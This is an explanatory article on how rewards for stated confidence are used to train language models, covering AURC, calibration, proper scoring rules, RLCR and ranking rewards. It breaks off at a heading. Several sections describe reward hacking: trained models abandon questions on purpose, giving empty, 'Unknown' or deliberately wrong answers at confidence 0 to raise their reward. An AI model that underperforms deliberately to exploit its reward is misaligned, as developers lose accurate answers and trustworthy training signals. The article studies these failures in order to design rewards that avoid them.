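# Ranking rewards for AI confidence and the incentives they create

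## How confidence is ranked and scored

Language models can state their confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1, meaning how likely the answer is to be correct. This is useful when a mistake is worse than a delay, because a clinic or a software team can keep the confident answers and send the others to a person or a stronger system. Models do this poorly without training, so since 2025 researchers have trained them with rewards that depend on the stated confidence. Most of these rewards score each answer alone. In 2026 several groups published rewards that also depend on how the confidence in one answer compares with the confidence in many others, and the two designs create different incentives.

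### Answering some questions and passing on the rest

Selective prediction means accepting only the answers whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold and passing on the rest. The idea is much older than language models. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who put a price on each refusal. The best rule is then to refuse whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds that price. Where nobody can name a price, a user can fix a tolerable error rate and ask for as many answers as possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9% while the network still answered for almost 60% of the test images. (They counted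 an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses.)

At a given confidence threshold, coverage is the share of questions whose answers the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted answers. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 120 of its answers have a confidence of 0.8 or more, and 6 of those 120 are wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 5%. Raising the threshold never increases coverage. It usually lowers selective risk, but can raise it if errors are more common among the most confident answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage over all thresholds. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) credits the curve to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

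A user with a fixed tolerance for error needs only one point on this curve. Coverage at risk, written C@r, is the largest coverage at which the error rate among accepted answers stays at or below r. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) uses it as a main measure for language models. In the example above, C@5 (coverage at 5% risk) is at least 60%, and it is higher if a lower threshold also keeps the error rate within 5%.

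C@r can drop to zero abruptly. Say a model gives a confidence of exactly 1.0 to 300 of its 1,000 answers and 18 of those are wrong. No threshold can separate answers with the same confidence, so even the strictest one accepts all 300, of which 6% are wrong. C@5 is then zero, unless the answers just below 1.0 are accurate enough to bring the error rate of the accepted answers under 5%.

### One number for the whole curve

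Researchers who compare methods often want a summary that does not depend on one user's tolerance. They usually use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) introduced. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of the error rate a user can expect if the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

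The calculation sorts the answers from most to least confident. It then finds the error rate from accepting only the first answer, the first two, the first three, and so on to the end, and averages those rates. Here is the calculation for four answers, two right and two wrong, in two different orders.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Risk if the order is right, wrong, wrong, right | Risk if the order is wrong, right, right, wrong |
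|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Average (AURC) | | 41.7% | 58.3% |

Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), gives these two orders the same score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect order scores 100%, and a random one scores 50% on average. Each of the two orders has four pairs of a correct answer and a wrong one. The correct answer ranks higher in two pairs and lower in the other two, so AUROC is 50% for both orders.

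The difference in AURC comes entirely from whether the error is ranked first or last. An error ranked first is in the accepted set at every coverage level, and at low coverage few other answers dilute it. At 25% coverage, it is the only accepted answer. An error ranked last counts only at full coverage, where it is one of four answers.

A lower AURC is still not better for every user. Someone who tolerates 40% errors can accept only one answer in the first order, because every larger set exceeds that limit. The second order has a worse AURC but lets the same person accept three answers at a risk of 33.3%, which is three times the coverage. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), who train models on AURC in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, concede that improving it does not guarantee better coverage at any particular target risk.

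AURC also mixes the quality of the order with plain accuracy. With two right and two wrong answers, the best order (both right answers first) gives 20.8% and the worst gives 79.2%. No order gives zero, because full coverage includes the wrong answers. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv give the example of a classifier that is wrong 29% of the time. Even with a perfect confidence score, which would keep its risk at zero up to 71% coverage, its AURC would be 0.048. They subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder excess AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out that excess AURC still depends partly on accuracy. AUROC has the opposite limitation, since it ignores how many answers are right. When AURC falls after training, the model may be ordering its answers better or only getting more of them right,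 and checking accuracy and AUROC is necessary to tell which.

### The weight of an error at each rank

The average of the four error rates doesn't show how much each error contributes. A wrong answer in place j from the top of a list of N adds 1/j to the error rate when the accepted set reaches j answers. It adds 1/(j+1) at the next step, and so on down to 1/N at full coverage. Its total contribution is the sum of these fractions.

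The literature usually counts ranks from the other end, so let r be the rank from the least confident answer (r = 1) to the most confident (r = N). Write H_k for the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k, with H_0 = 0. The factor that multiplies an error at rank r is then

rank weight = H_N − H_(N−r),

and AURC is the sum of the rank weights of all wrong answers, divided by N. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive this form.

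For N = 4 the weights, from least to most confident, are 0.25, 0.583, 1.083 and 2.083, so an error at the top counts more than eight times as much as an error at the bottom. These weights reproduce the values in the table. In the order right, wrong, wrong, right, the errors have ranks 3 and 2, which gives (1.083 + 0.583) / 4 = 41.7%. In the order wrong, right, right, wrong, they have ranks 4 and 1, which gives (2.083 + 0.25) / 4 = 58.3%.

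The weights always sum to N, because the calculation splits one unit of weight equally among the accepted answers at each of the N coverage levels. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe AURC as a redistribution of the ordinary error rate. If the order is random, every answer has an average weight of 1 and the expected AURC equals the error rate. Because the total is fixed, an answer can gain weight only if other answers in the same list lose it, which matters once the weights enter a reward.

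Zhou and colleagues prove that as the pool grows, an answer's weight approaches −ln(1−b), where b is its relative rank, from 0 for the least confident to 1 for the most confident. An answer in the middle of the pool has a weight of about 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3, and one at the 99th 4.6. Under this formula, the most confident tenth of the answers carries about a third of the total weight, and the less confident half carries about 15%. The top answer's weight keeps growing with the size of the pool, and reaches about 7.9 in a pool of 1,536 answers, the size that Luo and colleagues use in training.

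Under these rank weights, swapping a wrong answer in place j with a right answer just after it lowers the weight on errors by 1/j. Correcting the order of the top two answers lowers it by 1, and correcting the order of answers 500 and 501 lowers it by 0.002. Both corrections raise AUROC by the same amount.

Researchers disagree about whether the curve should be this steep. Luo and colleagues defend it, arguing that confident answers stay in the accepted set as the threshold rises, so their errors do the most harm. Traub and colleagues call the weight on confident errors excessive. In their toy example with 20 predictions, AURC improves even though accuracy and AUROC both get worse. They find the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method made 446 errors and beat its rival in both accuracy and ranking, but its AURC was worse because of a handful of very confident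 errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) add in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the relative order of the most confident examples often means little.

The critics have the stronger argument for most uses. An average over all coverage levels gives a system that answers one question in a thousand the same weight as one that answers every question, and hardly anyone deploys a system that answers so few. But errors near the top of the ranking do matter most to a user who accepts low coverage in return for a very low error rate. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all N answers instead of by the number of accepted answers. The weight of an error then rises linearly with its rank, and the two orders in the table get the same score.

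Language models favour round confidences such as 0.8 and 0.9, so answers often tie, and ties need separate handling. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jäger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found that an earlier AURC program ranked tied answers in an arbitrary order, as if a threshold could separate them, which added considerable noise. A fairer method gives each tied answer the average weight of the tied places. If all four answers in the example have the same confidence, each gets a weight of 1 and AURC is 50%, the plain error rate.

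### Calibration

None of these measures depends on calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers with that confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each should be correct.

Confidence is supposed to match the success probability, written q, which is the actual chance that an answer is correct, given what the model can know. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, an answer is right or wrong as soon as the model has written it. A predictor with limited information or computing time can still be uncertain which it is, and q refers to that uncertainty.

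Nobody can observe q for a single answer, so researchers measure calibration on groups of answers. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, but a value near zero does not prove good calibration, because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out within a bin.

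Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 0.7 for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 50%, and no threshold can pick out its better answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach use such a constant confidence to argue that ECE does not measure what selective prediction needs. A model that is right half the time and states 0.25 for every right answer and 0.15 for every wrong one ranks its answers perfectly, but its ECE is 0.45, which is very poor.

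Any rescaling of confidence that keeps the order and creates no ties leaves AURC, AUROC and C@r unchanged, even if it changes ECE. Luo and colleagues saw this on medical licensing exam questions when they applied temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction for overconfidence, to a model whose confidence was nearly always high. The correction compressed its confidence into the range from 0.38 to 0.62 but did not improve selective prediction.

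### How training uses the numbers

These rewards are used in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer against a known solution. In the basic version, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, and the training step then makes text that earned a high reward more likely. Damani and colleagues point out that this reward encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer earns the same 0 as an admission of ignorance. After such training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, their model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect from a model that claims near-certainty every time. To train confidence as well, researchers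 ask the model to write its confidence as a number after its answer. The number is then part of the text, so the same training step can change it.

During training, the model answers each question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, so that both the answers and the confidences vary. Each sampled response is called a rollout. Luo and colleagues sample 32 rollouts for each of 48 questions at every step, which gives the pool of 1,536.

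The usual algorithm for turning these rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. An older method trained a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that rollout. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one of four rollouts is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero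 and the model learns nothing from the question.

The division can erase information that a designer puts into the size of the reward. In this example, the advantages would be exactly the same if a right answer earned 10 instead of 1. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that this holds for any group with only two distinct reward values in fixed proportions. Luo and colleagues leave the division out.

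GRPO compares rollouts under any reward, but only after the rewards are known and only among rollouts for the same question. The two kinds of confidence reward differ in how the reward itself is calculated.

A per-answer reward depends only on whether one answer is correct and the confidence stated for it. In the standard example, from Damani and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus the squared difference between the confidence and that 1 or 0. The squared difference is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

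A ranking reward also depends on how an answer's confidence compares with that of the other answers in its pool, the set of answers being compared. Luo and colleagues use the rank weights of AURC as the reward, with a plus sign for right answers and a minus sign for wrong ones. In a pool of four, a right answer with a confidence of 0.8 ranks first and earns 2.083 if the other confidences are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, but ranks last and earns 0.25 if they are 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. Rodriguez and Rohrbach use the pool to find the confidence threshold that gives the largest coverage at a set risk. They then reward right answers for being above the threshold and wrong answers for being below it, by an amount that depends on the distance. A wrong answer with the same confidence can therefore earn a positive reward under a strict risk tolerance and a negative one under a loose tolerance.

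With a ranking reward, changing the confidence in one answer can change the reward for another. In the pool with confidences 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, suppose the model had stated 0.9 instead of 0.6. The right answer at 0.8 would drop to second place, and its reward would fall from 2.083 to 1.083. Under the per-answer reward, it would still receive 0.96.

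## The case for scoring each answer on its own

Supporters of per-answer rewards want a model to give its best answer to every question and to state honestly how likely that answer is to be right. They look for a reward whose expected value is highest when the model does both, regardless of how it does on other questions. Damani and colleagues proved in 2025 that one simple reward has this property. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues then worked out which other rewards share it and trained models on rewards that lack it.

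### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to a model that states the true success probability q. It is strictly proper if stating any other confidence gives a worse expected score.

The standard example, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Lower is better, and for a confidence c the expected value is

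q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²
= (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model's choice of c affects only the first term of the second line, and that term is zero only at c = q.

Other penalties that look just as sensible fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference. An answer with a success probability q of 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 at an honest confidence of 0.7, but only 0.30 at a confidence of 1. The model would do best to state a confidence of 1 whenever q is above 0.5 and 0 whenever it is below.

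The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Unlike the Brier penalty, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1.

A proper scoring rule gives a model no reason to answer well. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that its answer is right. The penalty is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and it is much easier to write nonsense with a confidence of 0 than to be certainly right. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

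The collapse did not occur when the reward applied only to the part of the text where the model assesses its answer and states its confidence. The reward then had no direct influence on the answer, and accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%. But the stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53.

### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues call their reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It is correctness minus the Brier score, so its expected value is

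q − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (c − q)².

Both parts of their theorem follow from this formula. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when c = q. With honest confidence, the expected reward is q², so it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a success probability of 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an answer with a probability of 0.3. A deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so even a poor attempt with honest confidence has a higher expected reward.

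In training, the reward improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. On HotpotQA, where training for correctness alone had left the model badly overconfident, RLCR cut the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1%, less than a percentage point lower than after correctness-only training. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% after correctness-only training.

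The gains were smaller outside the training data. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on HotpotQA had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.40 before any training. The gains also depended on the model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and finite training may fall well short of it.

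### Why the logarithmic score breaks the theorem

Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule would preserve the incentive to report confidence honestly, but might not preserve the incentive to answer well. The latter holds only if, at every confidence level, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than λ, the bonus for a right answer.

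For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c. It is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no finite bonus covers every case. At a confidence of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30 for a right answer and 0.11 for a wrong one, and a bonus of 1 is too small to offset the difference of 2.20.

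Damani and colleagues built a small prediction game to see whether a model would find this loophole. Each round had five possible outcomes with unknown probabilities. The model saw between zero and five past draws and was asked to predict the next one, but it could also give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic version of the reward, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. Under RLCR, it kept predicting outcomes and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The logarithmic version did much less harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and the researchers saw no sign that the model was giving up.

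The problem is also easy to contain, because a smaller logarithmic penalty confines the loophole to very low success probabilities. Tan and colleagues multiplied the penalty by about 0.19, so deliberate errors increased the reward only at confidences lower than their models could state. Accuracy then stayed close to that of training on correctness alone. The size of the penalty relative to the bonus matters more to a designer than the choice between Brier and logarithmic scoring.

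### Conditions for a reward that errors cannot exploit

RLCR is one member of a large family. Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where both functions are smooth. They call such a reward non-hackable if honest confidence and best effort together are an optimal policy, and they prove that this requires exactly three conditions:

1. The slopes of the two functions are linked, so that f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence. This makes honesty a candidate for the best policy, since it is what one gets by setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero at c = q.
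2. This common ratio is never positive. A right answer then never earns less for being more confident, and a wrong answer never earns more.
3. As the confidence approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If the ratio in the second condition is negative everywhere, honesty and effort are strictly better than any alternative. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence, meets the three conditions only in the weak sense, because misstating its confidence doesn't lower the model's reward.

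The third condition rules out deliberate errors. Under a proper reward with honest confidence, a small increase in q changes the expected reward at a rate of f(q) − g(q), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. This difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. If it is at least zero there, it is at least zero everywhere, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

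If the condition fails, a model can raise its reward by being wrong on purpose, without misstating its confidence. Suppose a model that states its confidence honestly earns more on average when its chance of being right is 0.1 than when it is 0.3. On a question where its chance is 0.3, it can try properly one time in three, write gibberish otherwise, and always state 0.1. It is then right 10% of the time, as stated, and gets the higher average reward.

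RLCR meets the third condition with nothing to spare. At a confidence of 0, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer also earns 0. Any heavier penalty makes the right answer worth less than the wrong one. With the Brier penalty doubled, the expected reward for an honest attempt is

q − 2q(1 − q) = q(2q − 1).

At q = 0.3, the expected reward for an attempt is −0.12, while a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by not trying. With the ordinary penalty, the same attempt has an expected reward of 0.09.

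The next table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four reward functions, calculated from the published formulas. A deliberate error with a confidence of 0 (or very close to 0, for the logarithmic score) receives a reward of 0 in every column, so a negative number means that a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

| Success probability | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Correctness with logarithmic score | Brier score alone |
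|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

Under the doubled penalty, giving up is better whenever q is below 0.5. Under the logarithmic reward with a bonus of 1, it is better whenever q is below about 0.65. With the Brier score alone, giving up is better than any attempt that is not certain to succeed.

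### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small open models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Qwen 2.5 is the most informative because they trained it on all four of their datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K consist of mathematics problems. HotpotQA gives the model ten source texts, two of which it needs to answer the question. HotpotQA-Modified removes two of the ten. A third of its questions are easy because both removed texts are irrelevant, a third are medium because one is needed, and a third are hard because both are needed and the model must answer from memory.

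The researchers sampled eight rollouts for each question and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table below shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 on the two datasets where the choice of reward mattered most.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | medium | hard | DeepMath: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
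| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, accuracy was close to zero on all four datasets. The doubled penalty was more selective on HotpotQA-Modified. Compared with correctness-only training, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up where its chances of being right were poor. The logarithmic reward, under which giving up is the better strategy across a wider range of chances, caused larger losses at every difficulty level. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

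On DeepMath, both rewards destroyed the model's accuracy. A developer would notice that at once, but could easily miss a loss limited to some questions. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may rise during training while the model abandons a subset of the questions.

The theory is less successful at predicting when the damage occurs. Under the doubled penalty, accuracy on the original HotpotQA was 65.1%, against 65.7% with correctness only. This small drop is easy to explain, since the model had all the sources it needed and a good chance of answering most questions correctly. The result on the hardest third of BigMath is harder to explain. The model was right on only about 32% of these questions, so giving up should have earned more reward on many of them, yet accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to determine when models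 find the loophole.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good accuracy either. The Brier-log hybrid, one of the rewards tested, gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It strictly satisfies all three conditions, but the model trained with it answered only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath questions correctly, 20 points below correctness-only training. The paper describes the accuracies under non-hackable rewards as largely similar to the correctness-only result, which is true of most of them, but the hybrid is an exception.

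A possible reason follows from the formulas, although Tan and colleagues do not test it. More effort always raises the expected reward under these schemes, but on hard questions the increase may be very small. If a model raises its success probability from 0.05 to 0.10, its expected reward rises by 0.05 under correctness-only training, 0.0075 under RLCR, and about half that under the hybrid. On DeepMath, the schemes that reward such improvements least also tended to give the lowest accuracy. If this is the cause, a larger bonus for correctness would help, and the three conditions allow a bonus of any size.

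### Averaging over users with different standards

A second line of work, on when a model should decline to answer, leads to the same family of rewards. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a threshold t and giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a success probability of 0.8 then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, while one with 0.7 has an expected score of −0.2. In general, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" exactly when the success probability q is above t.

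Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train a model on this rule directly. They drew a random threshold for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces the failure to the training method. GRPO's division by the standard deviation had removed most of the information about the threshold, and the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. In that paper, a model trained without the division, and with rewards scaled down at high thresholds, did respond to the threshold. When the threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to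 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%.

Wu and colleagues found a different way around the problem. They let the model state its confidence c and applied the threshold afterwards, counting the answer as given if c is at least t and as withheld otherwise. They also rescaled the points to keep them bounded: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for a withheld one. The reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Thresholds below c make up a share c of the total and count the answer as given. Those above c count it as withheld and together contribute c − c². The result is

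right answer: c + c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
wrong answer: −c + c − c² = −c².

These are exactly the rewards of RLCR. One reason to use the squared error is that it is the average reward a model receives from users whose required success probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Other assumptions about the users give other rewards. Wu and colleagues show that putting more weight on very tolerant and very strict users produces a logarithmic score with its extremes cut off. Averaging Kalai's original, unscaled points evenly over the thresholds produces the Brier-log hybrid, which punishes confident errors very heavily. Tan and colleagues prove that any reward that meets their three conditions is a weighted average over thresholds, plus a fixed amount for right answers that is at least as large as the fixed amount for wrong ones. Choosing a per-answer reward therefore means deciding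 how much weight to give each kind of user.

This interpretation also makes calibration useful in its own right. A user who needs a 90% chance of a right answer can set the threshold at 0.9 and accept or reject each answer as it arrives. How well this works depends on how well the calibration carries over to new questions. Wu and colleagues found encouraging evidence when they trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered far fewer questions correctly than Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, but its calibration error was about the same as theirs.

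### The objection to rewards based on AURC

AURC also averages over users, but each of its users accepts a fixed share of the answers, such as the most confident 30%, however likely those answers are to be right. Only the order of the confidences affects which answers these users accept, which is why supporters of per-answer rewards object to AURC. Tan and colleagues point out that the AURC reward of Luo and colleagues is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not necessarily reward calibration.

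Suppose a model's stated confidences exactly match its probabilities of success, and then all of them are halved. An answer with a 0.9 probability of success now has a stated confidence of 0.45. Under RLCR, this change would lower the answer's expected reward by about 0.20, the squared difference between 0.9 and 0.45. The ranking reward stays the same because the order of the answers is unchanged, so it provides no incentive to correct the error.

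A confidence of 0.9 from such a model therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. Whoever deploys the model has to collect answers with known outcomes and find out which threshold gives an acceptable error rate. They may have to do this again when the questions change. This is a modest burden for a hospital or company that already tests models on its own data, but someone who asks a single question will find the number hard to interpret.

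The objection is about what the confidence means, and it does not show that per-answer rewards lead to a better ordering of answers. Tan and colleagues did not train a model on a ranking reward. Their three conditions also apply only to rewards that depend on one answer and its own confidence, so they leave open whether a model can gain reward through deliberate errors when the reward depends on a whole pool of answers.

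## The case for rewarding the order of confidence

If a hospital accepts only the answers above a confidence threshold, its error rate depends only on which answers it accepts. Supporters of ranking rewards conclude that training should teach a model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and that the exact confidence values matter much less. Three research groups published rewards of this kind between May and November 2026.

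### Why calibration is not enough

Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. A model that always states a confidence equal to its accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing among answers. Badly scaled confidences still work well if they rank correct answers above wrong ones. Rodriguez and Rohrbach give a more extreme example of a model that is always wrong but perfectly calibrated, because it always states a confidence of 0.

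Rescaling the numbers after training cannot repair a bad order either. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one, and show that a correction that keeps the order does not narrow the gap. They note that temperature scaling can change the order in some classifiers, because it acts on the scores of all classes at once. It cannot change the order when it acts on a single stated confidence.

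Supporters of per-answer rewards can reply that the constant confidence exposes a weakness of calibration error as a measure, and that RLCR does reward a model for distinguishing answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 0.9 probability of being correct and half have a 0.5 probability. Under RLCR's formula, honest confidence gives an average expected reward of 0.53, while a constant confidence of 0.7 gives 0.49.

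But this incentive is very weak near the top of the scale, where strict users need it most. By the same formula, a model that states 0.95 for an answer with a success probability of 0.99 loses only 0.0016 in expected reward. Yet a user who tolerates one error in a hundred would accept the answer at 0.99 and reject it at 0.95. Rodriguez and Rohrbach see this as the typical failure of per-answer training, since a model can look well calibrated on average without ordering its most confident answers sharply enough.

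Another argument is that the right threshold for accepting an answer depends on the model's other answers. RLCR also averages over thresholds, but each one sets a minimum probability for a single answer. Many users instead want to limit the error rate across all the answers they accept. Suppose a calibrated model states 0.99 for 80 answers and 0.80 for another 20. Accepting all 100 gives 4.8 expected errors, which is within a 5% tolerance. If the model had stated 0.94 for the first 80, those alone would have an expected error rate of 6%, so the user could accept none of the 100. The argument has force because trained models are not perfectly honest; if they were, the user could work out the right threshold afterwards from the stated probabilities.

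A bad order can also make procedures that offer a statistical guarantee stop too early. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge which of two responses is better. An earlier procedure guarantees a chosen level of agreement with human judges. It tests confidence thresholds from the strictest downwards and stops when it can no longer rule out too much disagreement. A few highly confident errors can therefore stop it immediately, however good the rest of the order is. With GPT-4 as the judge, Jin and colleagues found that agreement with people did not reliably rise with confidence. They trained a small separate network to score confidence, penalising it whenever a judgement people agreed with did not score higher, by a set margin, than one they disagreed with. The procedure then met its target agreement levels more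 often.

### RLSR: a reward for each place in the order

Luo and colleagues call their method RLSR, for Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model answers 48 questions 32 times each. Every response contains reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of possible mistakes and a confidence.
2. A program checks each answer against the known solution.
3. The algorithm puts all 1,536 responses in one list and sorts them by confidence, regardless of which question they answer.
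4. Each response receives the AURC rank weight for its place, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Tied responses get the average weight of the places they share. A response in the required format earns 1 extra.
5. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the same question from each response's reward and updates the model.

The ranking therefore covers all the questions, but the final comparison is still between responses to the same question. The table below applies the published formula, without the format reward, to two questions with three responses each.

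| Question | Answer | Confidence | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 | 6 | +2.45 | +1.74 |
| A | wrong | 0.7 | 4 | −0.95 | −1.66 |
| A | right | 0.6 | 3 | +0.62 | −0.09 |
| B | wrong | 0.8 | 5 | −1.45 | −1.03 |
| B | right | 0.5 | 2 | +0.37 | +0.78 |
| B | wrong | 0.3 | 1 | −0.17 | +0.25 |

The less confident right answer to question A has a slightly negative advantage because the more confident right answer raised the average. The wrong answer to question B with a confidence of 0.3 has a positive advantage because another wrong answer had a confidence of 0.8. Training therefore changes the confidence as well as the answer. When all 32 answers to a question are right, training on correctness alone gets no signal from them, but RLSR and RLCR still reinforce the more confident ones.

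### Why right answers need a reward

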